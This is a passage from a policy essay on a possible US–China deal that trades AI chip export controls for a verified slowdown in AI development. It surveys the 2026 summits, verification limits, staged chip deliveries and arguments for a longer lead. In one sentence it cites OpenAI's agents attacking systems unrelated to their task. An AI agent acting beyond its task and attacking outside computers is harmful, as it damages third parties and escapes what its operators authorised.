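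Research is even harder to monitor, and a limit on large training runs would miss much of it. Embedded evaluators could observe it, but an American company that admits METR would probably not admit Chinese officials, and Chinese companies would be just as reluctant to admit Americans. The two governments might have to agree on a neutral team, or on equipment that reports only whether a company is keeping to a limit.

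Such equipment is still at an early stage. In *We Need AI Treaties. This Is How We Get Them* (2026), an interview shared by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Tim Fist and Janet Egan discuss what verification technology AI treaties would need and why it is hard to build. For now, inspectors could best check limits on chips and very large training runs, but other limits would do more to slow AI research.

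### What the two governments have done

The official talks on AI go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced a dialogue on AI as a formal result of the summit, but Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Chinese and American teams then discussed AI during trade consultations just before Xi's return visit, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* reported on 21 September 2026.

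After Xi's visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main points on AI. The two countries set up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about risks and benefits, planned the next exchange for November at the latest, and agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

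The Chinese account is nearly the same. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel together as one outcome, and none of the eight concerns chips or the pace of AI development. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, but Xinhua still used "AI". Governments that wanted to limit superintelligence would need to agree on what it is.

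The armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), but some experts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

The incident channel could be useful even without any limit on AI. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked Chinese computers by mistake, as OpenAI's agents attacked systems unrelated to their task, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. That would reduce the danger of war, but the channel would not help either government find out whether the other was slowing down.

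ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

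Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

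On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Common rules on incidents and checks would make a later slowdown easier to verify, but the plan does not include a slowdown or an offer of chips.

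Neither government has publicly proposed the exchange that Goldstein and Salib describe. In September, Beijing rejected the idea of slowing down, and Xi did not offer to do so when he later called for cooperation on safety.

### Should chips be part of the talks at all?

In September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing AI development. It proposed that they define urgent safety concerns and share research, so that they could keep control over AI while still competing.

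MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, prefer a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation or discussion of export controls. They want both countries to send senior officials together with technical experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. An article published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each country improves its own safety practices, and describes binding, enforceable agreements as probably not possible at the moment.

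Keeping chips out of the talks prevents the hardest dispute from holding up easier topics. Experts can compare tests for biological weapons without agreeing on what Nvidia may sell. But such limited talks cannot solve the problem in the table of scores, where each country slows down only if it expects the other to. They are more useful as preparation for trading chips for a slowdown, since they could produce the tests and working contacts that inspectors would need.

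### Chips cannot be taken back

The most obvious risk is that China could take the chips and then leave the deal. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Two million would provide almost 2 million petaflops of 16-bit computing power, more than China's total of 1.59 million at the end of 2025, if that total also counts 16-bit operations.

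Delivering the chips in stages would limit the damage if China broke the deal. If the United States sent 250,000 H200s every three months and China broke the deal after six months, China would keep 500,000 chips, equal to about 31% of its computing power at the end of 2025. That would still be a large gain for six months of restraint. Smaller batches would reduce the American loss but would also give China less reason to join.

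For Washington, rented computing power is a better offer than chips because the supplier can switch it off. Rhodium Group examined a scenario in which Chinese companies rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. The cloud companies could also keep records of how customers used the chips, which would help inspectors. But Beijing would value this access less than chips in its own data centres, because the supplier could cut it off.

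AI Frontiers suggests tying the quality of exported chips to that of China's own chips, to keep the American compute advantage at a fixed, favourable level. The rule would be predictable, but it would not reward China for slowing down, because Chinese companies would get better American chips when Huawei improved its own, whether or not China had slowed its AI development.

### Who gains from waiting

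China might also talk for years while it builds more chip factories. The Rhodium Group scenarios suggest how much leverage the US could lose this way. If Chinese chip production grew slowly, the expected American compute advantage in 2030 would be 17-fold under strict enforcement but only fivefold under the more transactional approach, which is based on rented compute. If AI methods improve sixfold each year, that difference is worth about eight months of lead.

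If Chinese production grew quickly, the two ratios would be five and three, and the difference would be worth less than four months. Offering to relax the controls, or threatening to tighten them, would then give the US much less leverage. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

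This objection is partly an argument for bargaining soon. If the controls are losing value anyway, the United States should try to get something for them first. It could set a deadline after which the offer shrinks, and keep the controls in full force until inspectors confirm that China has slowed down. China would then gain nothing by dragging out the talks.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China: Talk, But Don't Sign Anything* warns that agreements can fail in two ways. A country may leave and build what it likes while its former partners are still holding back, or it may stay and break the rules in secret. The paper cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited battleships, as an example of the first. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. A country leaving an AI agreement would be more dangerous, because it can resume training much faster than it can build a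 battleship. A deal would need to give each side early warning and the right to resume as soon as the other did.

### Would Beijing believe the offer, or want it?

China has good reasons to doubt an American promise to lift controls. Washington reversed its restriction on the H20 within months, and it tightened the rules on remote access just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip curbs would test the détente. If Congress passes its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China, the president will be unable to offer them for at least 18 months.

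Congress could make the offer more credible by passing a law that specifies what China has to do, who verifies it, and which export licences the US would then grant, so that a later president could not quietly refuse them. Congress has shown little sign of wanting to pass such a law. China would not have to trust the US as much if the US promised small, early deliveries, because China could slow down a little and see whether the chips arrived.

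The distrust goes beyond chips. In the Townhall column *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American visitor to Beijing recalls telling a counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One remark is weak evidence of official policy, but it shows why American negotiators should be careful with Cold War precedents. A Chinese official may associate them with the Soviet collapse more than with the agreements Americans remember for making war less likely.

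Beijing may not want American chips enough to accept a slowdown in exchange for them. It has discouraged purchases of the H200, and the Carnegie Endowment wrote in 2025 that Beijing had signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips filling the gaps. If so, v would be small in the scores, and the trade would depend mainly on the threat. China's AI developers want the chips much more than their government does, but the deal would be with the government.

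Washington could instead offer chipmaking machines, which would help China become self-sufficient. They would be the most damaging concession if the deal failed, because China could keep making chips with them for years. The United States also cannot offer EUV machines without Dutch consent.

### Companies and other countries

A deal between governments has to bind companies. Beijing can order Chinese developers to slow down, but Washington has only the White House Accord, which is voluntary and does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Unless Congress passed a limit like the one Amodei proposes, China would be slowing down in return for a promise that American companies could ignore.

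Other countries could also use the pause to catch up. This is a small problem at first, because nearly all the leading developers are American or Chinese, but it grows as training becomes cheap enough for more developers. The United States could make its chip exports to other countries conditional on the same limits, and something like the Manchester Compact could give those countries a say in writing the limits. The United States and China could therefore start a deal on their own, but other countries would soon have to join for it to last.

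### The case for a longer lead first

The opposite view is that the United States should negotiate limits from a stronger position. CNAS researchers Michelle Nie and Daniel Remler argue that the country should lengthen its lead by expanding technology protections during the talks with China, starting with gaps such as remote access. CNAS's earlier *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* (2024) warned that a strategy based on control would put the United States at a disadvantage.

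Chris McGuire, the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia in Trump's first term, agrees. He argues in CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* for a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure, because he thinks the Chinese government is largely unwilling to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. Jenkins (2026) objects in *Selling Our Way to National Insecurity* that a country cannot claim to be winning the AI race while it gives its competitor the tools to catch up.

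Relaxing export controls could shrink the United States' share of the chip market as well as its lead in AI. China has few chips to export because its limited production goes to its own developers. CNAS (2025) warned that large sales of the H200 would speed up China's AI and also free Chinese-made chips for customers abroad, where they would compete with American ones.

A longer lead would make the United States more willing to slow down, because Chinese cheating would do it less harm. If x were 1 instead of 3, it could accept a deal with 50% confidence that China would comply, instead of 75%. But the same lead would make an equal slowdown less attractive to China, because China would be stuck further behind. If that lowered China's score for a joint slowdown from 1 to −1, v + t would have to exceed 4 instead of 2. In the example, pressure alone could make China slow down while the United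 States carried on only if throttling lowered China's score by more than 3 points, and a government under that much pressure might retaliate over rare earths or Taiwan instead.

For now, both views recommend similar policies. China will not make concessions for chips it can smuggle or rent without permission, so Washington has to close those routes whether it wants to trade the controls or keep them. Rhodium Group calls this a prerequisite for a coherent policy in either of its scenarios. The two views differ on what to do once the controls work, when the trade Goldstein and Salib propose would offer China the most but also leave the United States with the most to lose. If safety researchers need more time than the American lead can provide, relaxing working controls would be one of the few things Washington could offer in return for China's agreement to slow down.
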